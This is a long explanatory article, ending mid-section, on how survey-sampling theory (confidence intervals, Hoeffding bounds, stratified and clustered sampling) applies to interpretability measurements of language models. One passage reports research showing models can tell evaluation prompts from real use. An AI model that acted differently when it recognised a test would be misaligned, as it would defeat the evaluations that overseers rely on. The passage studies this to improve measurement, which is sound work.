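# Statistical sampling guarantees for interpretability of very large models

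## Why interpretability results rest on samples, and what a guarantee says

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks, mostly large language models, arrive at their outputs. A language model takes a prompt split into short pieces of text called tokens, runs it through a stack of layers, and produces a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. One run from prompt to scores is called a forward pass. A researcher with access to the model can record every intermediate number, but there are billions of them and they are unlabeled.

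Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to supply the labels. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, compare it to breaking one enormous function into subfunctions and meaningful intermediate variables. A typical finding might be that a certain part of the model identifies whom a pronoun refers to. That claim covers every prompt of some kind, but the researcher has tried only some of them, so it is an estimate from a sample, whether or not it is reported with an error bar. Statisticians worked out the theory of such estimates decades ago, for censuses and household surveys, and much of it applies here.

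### Components, patches and circuits

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can measure or alter on its own. A neuron is a small component, a single number that a layer computes at each token. An attention head is a larger one that moves information between token positions, for example from "Anna" to "she" in a sentence about Anna. Connections between parts are also components.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that researchers take to stand for one concept. For example, activations might lie far along one direction whenever the text is a legal contract. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, which is called superposition.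 *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that superposition makes features harder to isolate. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. According to Maleki and colleagues, these lists now reach tens of millions of candidate features.

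Recording a component shows when it is active, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether it matters. The standard intervention is activation patching. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the well-known test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", and the score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one, perhaps the same sentence with Mary handing over the drink, and runs the model on both. In a third, patched run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but sets one component to the value it had on the clean prompt. If the score is 3 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 1.5 on the patched run, the patch has recovered (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 75%, of the clean behaviour. Other researchers patch in the opposite direction,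 putting the corrupted value into the clean run to see how much the score falls. The two methods can give different results for the same component, because a component that is enough to restore a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping each component's value without rerunning the model for each one. The researcher computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each component's value moves slightly, and multiplies that rate by the change in value. If a neuron has the value 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the rate is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass (the gradient computation) yield an estimate for every component on a prompt pair. Because the method assumes that the network's response is linear, it can miss components where the response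 is nonlinear.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, on some researcher's account, produces a given behaviour. For the Mary and John sentence in GPT-2 Small, an early model with 144 attention heads, the largest circuit that Asiaee evaluates has 13 heads. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces what the full model does. In the version that *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) sets out, the components inside the circuit keep their clean values and everything outside takes its value from the other prompt. Faithfulness is then the share of the clean score that survives:

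$$S(c) = \frac{G(\text{circuit only}) - G(\text{corrupted})}{G(\text{clean}) - G(\text{corrupted})}$$

With the scores above, a circuit that reaches 2.7 by itself has a faithfulness of 5.7 / 6, or 95%.

### Why nobody measures everything

All of these are measurements on one prompt pair. Making every measurement would avoid sampling, and this is sometimes feasible for a small model and a short list of prompts, but it quickly becomes infeasible as either grows. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. The count is this high because a neuron takes a separate value at each token, and a researcher can patch each value separately. Each patch needs its own forward pass, so a full sweep for one prompt pair would take about ten months at a hundred passes a second.

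An effect that holds on one prompt pair may be absent on the next, so researchers usually want an average over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues point out that averaging further multiplies the number of passes. A thousand pairs would take 2.7 trillion passes. Patching neurons two at a time, to find those that compensate for each other, would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> passes for one prompt pair.

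Attribution patching avoids most of the compute needed to test every component, but its results are approximate and it doesn't reduce the number of possible prompts. A vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens gives 10<sup>4096</sup> possible strings of 1,024 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to run. Researchers therefore have to sample prompts with either method, and for exact patching in a large model they have to sample components too.

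Interpretability researchers already rely on samples, mostly without saying how far to trust them. Asiaee describes a typical workflow in which researchers use a few thousand prompt pairs and a few thousand interventions, then report one number. Maleki and colleagues say that many findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single-number results can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

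### What a survey statistician would want to know

Suppose a laboratory has one million prompt pairs built like the Mary and John sentence. It wants to know how often patching one attention head changes which name the model assigns the higher probability. Each pair has a value of 1 if the higher-probability name changes and 0 if it does not.

The million pairs are the population. The estimand is the exact population quantity the study is meant to estimate, here the share of 1s among the million pairs. An estimator is a rule for guessing the estimand from a sample, and the natural one here is the share of 1s in the sample.

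How good that rule is depends on the estimates it gives across all the samples the laboratory might have drawn. In a toy file of four pairs with values 1, 0, 0 and 0, the estimand is 0.25. Of the six possible samples of two pairs, three include the 1 and give an estimate of 0.5, and the other three give 0. No single sample gives 0.25, but the average of the six estimates is exactly 0.25. Bias is the difference between that average and the estimand, so under random selection this estimator has none. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average, here 0.0625, and its square root, 0.25, is the standard error.

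Now suppose a researcher always takes the first two pairs in the file. The estimate is 0.5 every time, so its variance is zero. Its bias is 0.25, and repeating the study would never reveal it.

The two procedures differ in inclusion probability, the chance that a given unit enters the sample. Random selection gives each of the four pairs a chance of one half, while the fixed rule always includes two of the pairs and never includes the other two. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) defines probability sampling as sampling in which every unit in the population has a known and positive inclusion probability. These probabilities need not be equal, since a researcher who knows them can correct for the differences by weighting.

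A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of the samples it could have drawn. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single range, and this has confused people from the start. When the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the term to English readers in a 1934 lecture, Arthur Bowley wondered in response whether it was "a confidence trick". Bowley wanted the chance that the true value lay inside the particular range he had. Neyman replied that nobody could calculate that without first assigning probabilities to the possible true values. By Brewer's account, Neyman settled for the weaker statement that either the true value lies within the limits or an improbable event has occurred, which at 95% means an event that happens at most one time in twenty.

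### Where the randomness comes from

The 95% has to refer to something random, and it is not obvious what is random in the laboratory's problem. Asiaee notes that a network's activations and outputs are deterministic for a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention. A chatbot's replies vary because the software uses the network's scores to draw each token at random, but patching experiments can measure the scores before that draw. Every pair in the file therefore has a definite value, 0 or 1, before anybody runs it.

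In a herd of cattle, each animal either would or would not test positive today. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* describes how *design-based* inference, a familiar method in survey statistics, treats those results as fixed constants, so the only randomness is in which animals the researcher selects. The probabilities come from the random number generator that picked the sample, and they are known exactly because the researcher chose them.

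The classic source is Neyman (1934). *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* criticizes the approach of two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, who needed to keep a sample of the 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages on seven characteristics. On other characteristics the agreement was often poor, and the spread of values matched even less well, including for the original seven. Their method also assumed that the quantities of interest were linearly related to the ones used for matching, but when Neyman plotted average income against birth rate across the districts, the line was far from straight. Neyman required an interval to keep its stated error rate whatever the unknown properties of the population, and random sampling, stratified or not, could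 meet that requirement.

*Model-based* inference instead treats the data as the output of a random process with an assumed mathematical form and aims to estimate that form, as *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses* explains. An interpretability researcher might assume that a head's effect shrinks steadily with the length of the prompt, fit a line to 50 prompts, and predict the effect on the other 999,950. This uses the data very efficiently if the assumption is right, but a wrong assumption can produce a narrow interval that misses the true value.

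Survey statisticians disagreed about this for years. In 1970, Richard Royall argued for returning to models and deliberate selection. Morris Hansen and two co-authors responded in 1983 with a case where the results were substantially distorted by a departure from Royall's model that was too small for most tests to detect. Brewer, who wanted to combine the two approaches, concluded that a model is useful when the sample is small, and that randomisation protects against a failed model as the sample grows.

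By that standard, interpretability seems well suited to the design-based approach. The population is often a file on a disk, there is no nonresponse as in household surveys, and another observation usually takes only a few forward passes. The case for statistical models is stronger when each observation takes a lot of work, for instance when a human expert has to judge it. Claims that extend beyond the file, to next year's users or the next version of the network, also require some kind of statistical model, because a random sample of this year's prompts gives no information about how likely next year's are to differ.

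### How many draws it takes

For the laboratory's question, the required number of draws follows from a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let *p* be the true share of 1s and *p̂* the share in a random sample of size *n*. Then for any margin *ε*,

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to *δ*, the error rate the laboratory will tolerate, and solving for *n* gives

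$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 737.8, so the laboratory needs 738 random draws. With three runs per pair, the sample takes 2,214 forward passes, compared with three million for the whole file.

The more familiar calculation uses the fact that averages of many random draws roughly follow a bell curve (the normal approximation). The variance of a 0-or-1 value is at most 0.25, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The sample size required for a margin of error of 0.05 is therefore 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², which rounds up to 385.

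Hoeffding's bound requires 738 draws, compared with 385 for the normal approximation, because it holds at every sample size and for every possible arrangement of 0s and 1s. It also holds for any score between 0 and 1, so the same 738 draws would be enough for an average recovery score. The normal approximation is least reliable when the behaviour is very rare or nearly universal. But 738 draws is more than the laboratory strictly needs, since by the normal approximation an estimate from a sample that size would land within 5 points about 99% of the time. Both numbers grow with the square of the precision, so a margin of 1 point takes 18,445 draws by Hoeffding and 9,604 by the normal approximation.

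The population size appears in neither formula, because a random draw has the same chance of landing on a 1 whether the file holds a million pairs or several billion, provided the share of 1s is the same. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015) states Hoeffding's bound for this case, a finite list from which no item is drawn twice. It also gives a refinement, due to Robert Serfling, that lowers the required sample size when the sample is a large part of the list. The refinement cuts the requirement from 738 pairs to 425 for a file of 1,000 pairs, but doesn't reduce it for a file of a million.

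So 738 random draws would also be enough to estimate what share of the 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla shift the output by more than a set amount on a given prompt pair. The draws would not identify which ones do. Each position has about one chance in 3.7 million of being sampled, so if only a handful were decisive, the sample would almost certainly miss them.

### What the guarantee covers

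Suppose 458 of the laboratory's 738 sampled pairs are scored 1. The laboratory can then report that patching this head changes the preferred name in 62% of the million pairs, give or take 5 points, using a procedure that errs at most one time in twenty. This guarantee covers only the pairs in this file. If they all follow one sentence template, the interval has no bearing on how the head behaves in ordinary prose. The guarantee also applies only to changes in the preferred name after one kind of patch. A different corrupted prompt or score would define a different estimand, with its own true value. The interval does not establish that the head "identifies the recipient", which is an interpretation of the number.

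The selection rule matters just as much. If the laboratory quietly drops the pairs on which the unpatched model gave the wrong name, it has changed the population. If it checks the running total every fifty draws and stops when the result looks good, the error rate no longer holds, because the calculation assumed a sample size fixed in advance. (Confidence sequences, a wider kind of interval, allow for repeated looks.)

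Hand-picked examples have no selection rule of this kind. A researcher who collects 738 striking cases can put them through the same formula and get the same 5 points, but the 95% would be meaningless, because it is a percentage of the samples that might have been drawn, and here there is no such set. Neyman wrote that "there is no room for probabilities" without random variation or random sampling. He allowed that a deliberately chosen sample may sometimes give perfect results, but attributed these to the investigator's intuition and good luck. Care in choosing the examples does not solve the problem, as Gini and Galvani's sample showed.

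Hand-picked examples are still good evidence for claims that don't require estimating a percentage. If a head is said never to change the answer, one prompt on which it does refutes that claim, however the researcher found the prompt.

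## Defining the claim and drawing the prompts

The laboratory's figure of 62% for how often a patch changes the preferred name depends on the choice of prompt population, intervention, score and averaging rule. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated, and drawing more prompts under the old choices won't estimate the new quantity.

Asiaee writes every target of this kind as a single average:

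$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here *X* is a prompt pair drawn from a declared population *D*, *I* is an intervention drawn from a declared distribution *Π*, and *Y* is the score. In the laboratory's case, *D* gives each of the million pairs an equal chance, *Π* contains one patch, and *Y* is 1 when the preferred name changes. *Π* can also cover a family of interventions. In one of Asiaee's examples, the researcher swaps internal values between two runs, picking each value with probability *p*. The claim that an explanation holds at *p* = 0.1, where disturbances are mild, is separate from the claim that it holds at *p* = 0.5, where they are severe. Likewise, a component's importance depends on the prompts and on how the researcher corrupts them, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

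### How the averaging rule can reverse a ranking

The averaging rule, one of the four choices, can determine which component ranks highest. Suppose a researcher patches two attention heads on four prompts and records how much each patch changes the score.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean of absolute effects | Absolute value of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
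| Head B | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Head A is twice as important as head B by one rule and half as important by the other. This could easily happen in practice. For example, if head A favours whichever name came first in the sentence, it helps when that name is the right answer and hurts when it isn't, so its effects mostly cancel. Head A matters more to a researcher who wants to know which heads take part in the task, while head B matters more to one who wants to know which heads push the model towards the right answer on balance.

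The absolute value of the mean also tends to be too large in small samples. Across the six possible samples of two from the four prompts, head A's absolute mean averages 1.0, double its true value of 0.5, because removing the sign stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Head B's also averages 1.0, so the difference between the heads disappears. The signed mean doesn't have this bias, so it is safer to estimate that, put an interval around it, and drop the sign at the end.

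Percentages raise a similar problem, because the result depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the differences for a circuit running alone are 3.6 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first and then dividing gives 2.05 / 2.05, or 100%. Dividing first gives 90% and 500%, which average to 295%, because prompts on which the full model's difference is near zero can dominate the average.

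Asiaee clips each recovery score to between 0% and 100%, which removes such outliers and allows Hoeffding's bound to be used. Clipping also changes the quantity being estimated. For example, a circuit that scores 50% on one prompt and 150% on another averages 100% before clipping and 75% after.

### The intervention is part of the claim

Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much a published faithfulness score depends on how researchers measured it. The usual test is ablation, overwriting part of the network's activity to remove its contribution. The paper lists six decisions behind any such test. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network, whether to overwrite whole components or only the connections between them, what value to write in, and at which token positions. The researcher also chooses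 whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. Among the seven earlier studies they compared, no two had made the same set of decisions.

They then retested the best-known circuit, the one for the Mary and John sentence in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had overwritten heads outside the circuit with average values from prompts that contain three unrelated names. When Miller and his co-authors overwrote connections instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. The connection-level test is arguably the fairer one, because the original researchers had described their circuit in terms of connections. Using values from a single other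 prompt instead of an average lowered the score, as did overwriting at every token position. Some combinations of these choices took it below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

Smaller details also affected the score. It was higher for one order of the names than for the other, and it kept rising as the researchers used more prompts to compute the average replacement value. Dividing before averaging gave much higher percentages than averaging before dividing, and a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, which an average alone would not show.

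A toy example in the same paper suggests that a better method would not settle which of these scores is right. The example uses a tiny network that a compiler built from a known program, so the researchers knew exactly what it computes, which is the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection supplies the network only with information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but swapping in values from another prompt preserves the information, so the connection can be left out.

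Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to fail on this network. They searched by swapping values, but earlier researchers had graded them against the circuit needed when values are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit needed when values are swapped, all three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until somebody specifies the ablation. The claim "the circuit is 87% faithful" is therefore incomplete. A researcher can state the ablation, as in "87% faithful when average values replace the heads outside the circuit", and put an interval around that score.

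### Coverage error

A researcher who wants to describe one population often has to draw from another. The sampling frame is the list or generator that actually supplies the sample, and coverage error is the difference between the true value for the frame and the true value for the population of interest. If the frame contains a share *W* of that population, with an average of *θ*<sub>in</sub> inside it and *θ*<sub>out</sub> outside it, then

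$$\text{coverage error} = (1 - W)(\theta_{\text{in}} - \theta_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose the laboratory wants to describe all sentences in which one person gives something to another, and its template accounts for 30% of them. The patch changes the preferred name in 62% of the template sentences and 20% of the others. The true rate across all these sentences is therefore 32.6%, so the coverage error is 29.4 points. Measuring all million pairs would reduce the width of the interval around 62% to zero but would not reduce the coverage error.

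In the classic demonstration from interpretability, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For randomly chosen neurons, they read the ten sentences from each source that activated the neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events with specific dates, such as a 1940 air battle and a 2006 stadium plan. Those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have reached a clear but wrong account of the neuron.

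Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources, and random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and his co-authors attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where each source occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The most extreme sentences from any one source therefore tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does.

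Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Between 23% and 30% of the word–neuron pairs showed such a trend within a single source, but only 1.9% showed one in all four sources. They recommended testing interpretations on several datasets.

Later researchers have tried to follow that advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took prompts from The Pile, a collection of smaller text datasets, and included at least two of those datasets in its prompt sets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Using two datasets is better than using one, but it does not make the prompts a random sample of any population.

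Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question is answerable. These features transferred inconsistently from one dataset to another. Simple classifiers they trained directly on the activations did better on data like their training data, but their performance on other datasets also varied a lot. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) traced one classifier's failure outside the original distribution to a single feature that stopped working there.

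The text used to train an autoencoder can affect which features there are to study. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on text unlike the model's own distribution produce feature sets that change with the random seed and are not robust across datasets. The difference in seed stability was more pronounced for instruction data than for ordinary web text.

Public text is also a different population from what users type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Researchers at OpenAI had a new model write the next reply to the openings of real conversations and counted various kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these predictions with the actual rates. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat,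 a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, by a factor of 2.44.

Those figures measure behaviour, so they may not carry over to the effects of internal components. The recent conversations were also an incomplete sampling frame, because OpenAI left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not let it use their data to improve models. Misbehaviour rates also drifted within a single model's deployment, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. "Real user traffic" therefore defines a population only when it comes with a date and a list of exclusions.

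### Test prompts and real use

Models can often tell test prompts from real ones, a difference that a researcher might not think to list. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The cues in its reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

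If a network processes a prompt differently when it looks like a test, a study of test prompts covers only a small part of the network's use. Researchers can normally correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the cases it underrepresents, but if the model recognises every test prompt, the sample contains no unrecognised ones to weight. Even if the model recognises 98.9% of test transcripts, the remaining 1.1% would have to represent the roughly 95% of real conversations that it doesn't take for tests.

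Measuring the gap has its own coverage problems. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a mixture of test and deployment transcripts. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. This is short of the near-perfect separation at OpenAI, but the models and transcripts were different. The choice of transcripts matters, since differences in which model wrote the deployment transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues also say that their public transcripts are unlikely to match any company's actual traffic.

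It is less clear how much recognition matters. Li and her co-authors treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can identify a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that some tasks would look suspicious anywhere. If the same tasks occur in real use, the model will suspect a test there too, and the evaluation still represents real use reasonably well.

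Researchers can check a sample by comparing how often a behavior occurs in it and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for a language model, counts how often the model mentions being tested. The rate in its safety tests was consistent with the rate in deployment, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. At OpenAI, the replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures of test awareness. Sampling from real use therefore seems to remove most of the gap, at least where researchers can access that data.

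### Stratified sampling

Once the population is defined, a simple random sample is valid but often wasteful, because it ignores what the researcher usually knows about every prompt in advance, such as its length, source or template. Stratification uses this information to divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately.

Suppose the laboratory wants to know how often a circuit running alone gives a different answer from the full model. Call each such case a failure. In its file, 90% of the prompts are short, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are long, with a failure rate of 40%. The overall rate is 4.9%, though the laboratory doesn't know any of these rates yet. With *N*<sub>h</sub> prompts in stratum *h* out of *N* in total, and a sample average of *ȳ*<sub>h</sub> in that stratum, the stratified mean is

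$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_h W_h\, \bar{y}_h, \qquad W_h = \frac{N_h}{N}$$

The weights come from the population and not from the sample, so the laboratory can draw from the strata at different rates without distorting the result. Zeli Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for any strata and any allocation, provided that the researcher fixes the allocation in advance and draws at least one item at random from each stratum. (Estimating the standard error takes at least two.)

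What the allocation affects is the variance. For a sample that is small relative to every stratum, this is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

where *n*<sub>h</sub> is the number of draws from stratum *h* and *S*<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores within it. There are two standard ways to divide a total of *n* draws:

$$n_h^{\text{proportional}} = n\,W_h, \qquad n_h^{\text{Neyman}} = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}$$

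Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the draws equal to its share of the population. Neyman allocation, from Neyman's 1934 paper, gives more draws to strata where scores vary more, which minimises the variance of the estimate for a fixed total number of draws. For a failure rate *p*, the standard deviation of the scores is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.099 for short prompts and 0.490 for long ones. With 1,000 draws, the designs compare as follows.

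| Design | Short prompts | Long prompts | Standard error | Simple random draws needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 100 | 0.0068 | 1,000 |
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 0.0057 | 1,416 |
| Neyman | 646 | 354 | 0.0044 | 2,428 |

Proportional allocation helps even though a simple random sample contains about the same mixture. A random sample might include 80 long prompts or 120, and since long prompts fail much more often, the estimate depends on how many are drawn. Fixing the number at 100 removes that source of error, which accounts for 29% of the variance here. Neyman allocation then shifts draws away from short prompts, where nearly every result is the same.

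Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before sampling. A bad guess leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it very imprecise. If the laboratory wrongly believed that the circuit almost never failed on long prompts, and so drew only 10 long prompts and 990 short ones, the standard error would be 0.0158, more than twice that of a simple random sample.

Yang Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in model evaluation. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, they used datasets where people had already judged every response, so they could check each estimate against the right answer. They sorted responses into ten strata by the score from an automatic judge and sampled a quarter of the responses. In datasets about which of two responses people prefer, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the right answer) was between 7% and 62%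 higher without these strata than with them. When they shuffled the scores so that the strata carried no information, the error was about the same as with no strata, so a poor choice of strata adds little error under proportional allocation.

Unequal allocation was riskier than proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues estimated each stratum's spread from the judge's confidence and allocated draws by Neyman's rule. Across 19 question-answering systems, this lowered the error for 13 and raised it for 6, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated every answer in the top stratum as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 draws to 5, but people had approved of only 77% of those answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation. They also warn against using too many strata. With 100 draws in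 one dataset, five score groups per task worked better than ten, which left most strata with only two draws each.

Zeli Liu and colleagues got better results from unequal allocation. They ran a smaller model ten times on each question and grouped the questions into five strata by how much the answers varied in meaning. Their method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than simple random sampling to reach the same accuracy. On one benchmark of academic questions, proportional allocation reduced the error to 91.4% of that of simple random sampling. Their allocation reduced it to 83.7%, close to the 82.8% that allocation based on the true standard deviations would have given.

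Their rule is much more cautious than it first appears, though, because it adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5. Apart from rounding, no stratum's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's. This limit probably prevented the kind of mistake that Yang Liu and his co-authors observed.

Another approach is to learn the standard deviations during the study. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that updates its estimate of each stratum's standard deviation as results arrive and uses those estimates to choose where to draw next. Adjusting the allocation during the study can make the confidence interval less reliable even when it improves the estimate. When Yang Liu and his co-authors used a pilot sample to adjust the allocation and then included the pilot results in the estimate, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only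 88% to 94% of the time. A laboratory can avoid this by using the pilot to fix the allocation and then estimating from fresh draws alone. In patching experiments, each draw takes little compute, so discarding a small pilot wastes little.

These studies measured the quality of answers, not the effects of internal components. But the formulas require only one number per prompt, so they also apply to a patching effect or a circuit's failure rate. It is uncertain whether a researcher can find strata that separate high effects from low ones.

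### Prompts that come in clusters

Stratification makes a sample more informative than a simple random sample of the same size, while clustering usually makes it less informative. Suppose the laboratory draws 100 templates at random from a very large collection and fills each with 50 different pairs of names. It has 5,000 prompts, but two prompts from the same template tend to give similar results, so the second adds less information than a prompt from a new template would.

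The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance under the design used, divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of equal size *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between the scores of two prompts in the same cluster, it is approximately

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The 5,000 prompts therefore carry as much information as 5,000 / 10.8, or about 463, independent ones. A researcher who ignores this will report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Writing more prompts per template hardly helps, because no number of prompts from these 100 templates can carry more information than 500 independent ones. Writing five prompts for each of 1,000 templates would keep the total at 5,000 but make it equivalent to about 2,778 independent prompts.

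Clusters are easy to overlook in interpretability because the unit of measurement is often a token. Suppose a researcher uses a million tokens from 1,000 documents to estimate how often a feature is active. If the correlation within a document is only 0.05, the design effect is about 51, and the estimate is only as precise as one from fewer than 20,000 independent tokens.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct the standard error without assuming equal clusters or estimating *ρ* separately. With *s*<sub>i,c</sub> for the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* for the overall average,

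$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

The added term multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average for every pair of questions in the same cluster, then sums the products. If the two scores tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual formula is close to correct.

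Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to results from the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points, a ratio of 3.05. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, a ratio of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without calculating it. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does this calculation for standard evaluation results.

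Evan Miller assumes that the questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions, and that the clusters are independent draws. Nobody drew them that way, so the resulting interval is model-based rather than design-based.

The same set of templates can also be strata or clusters, depending on the claim. The usual dataset for the Mary and John task has 15 sentence templates. If the claim covers only those 15 and the researcher samples from every one, they are strata, and differences between templates don't add to the sampling error. If the claim is about sentences of this kind in general, the templates are clusters. With a correlation of 0.2 between prompts from the same template, any number of prompts from the 15 templates gives at most as much information as 75 independent prompts. Even that limit assumes the templates are a random sample, but researchers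 wrote them by hand.

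## Rare activations and rare failures

A few hundred random prompts are enough to estimate how often a common event occurs. But most features from sparse autoencoders are inactive on nearly all text, and the failures that matter most for safety may occur once in a million prompts or less. A random sample of ordinary size would usually contain none of these rare activations or failures.

### What the strongest activations leave out

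Researchers usually get around this by reading only the passages that activate a neuron or feature most strongly, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT, and writing a label that fits them, such as "legal contracts".

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 text excerpts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, and a second copy of GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of test text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

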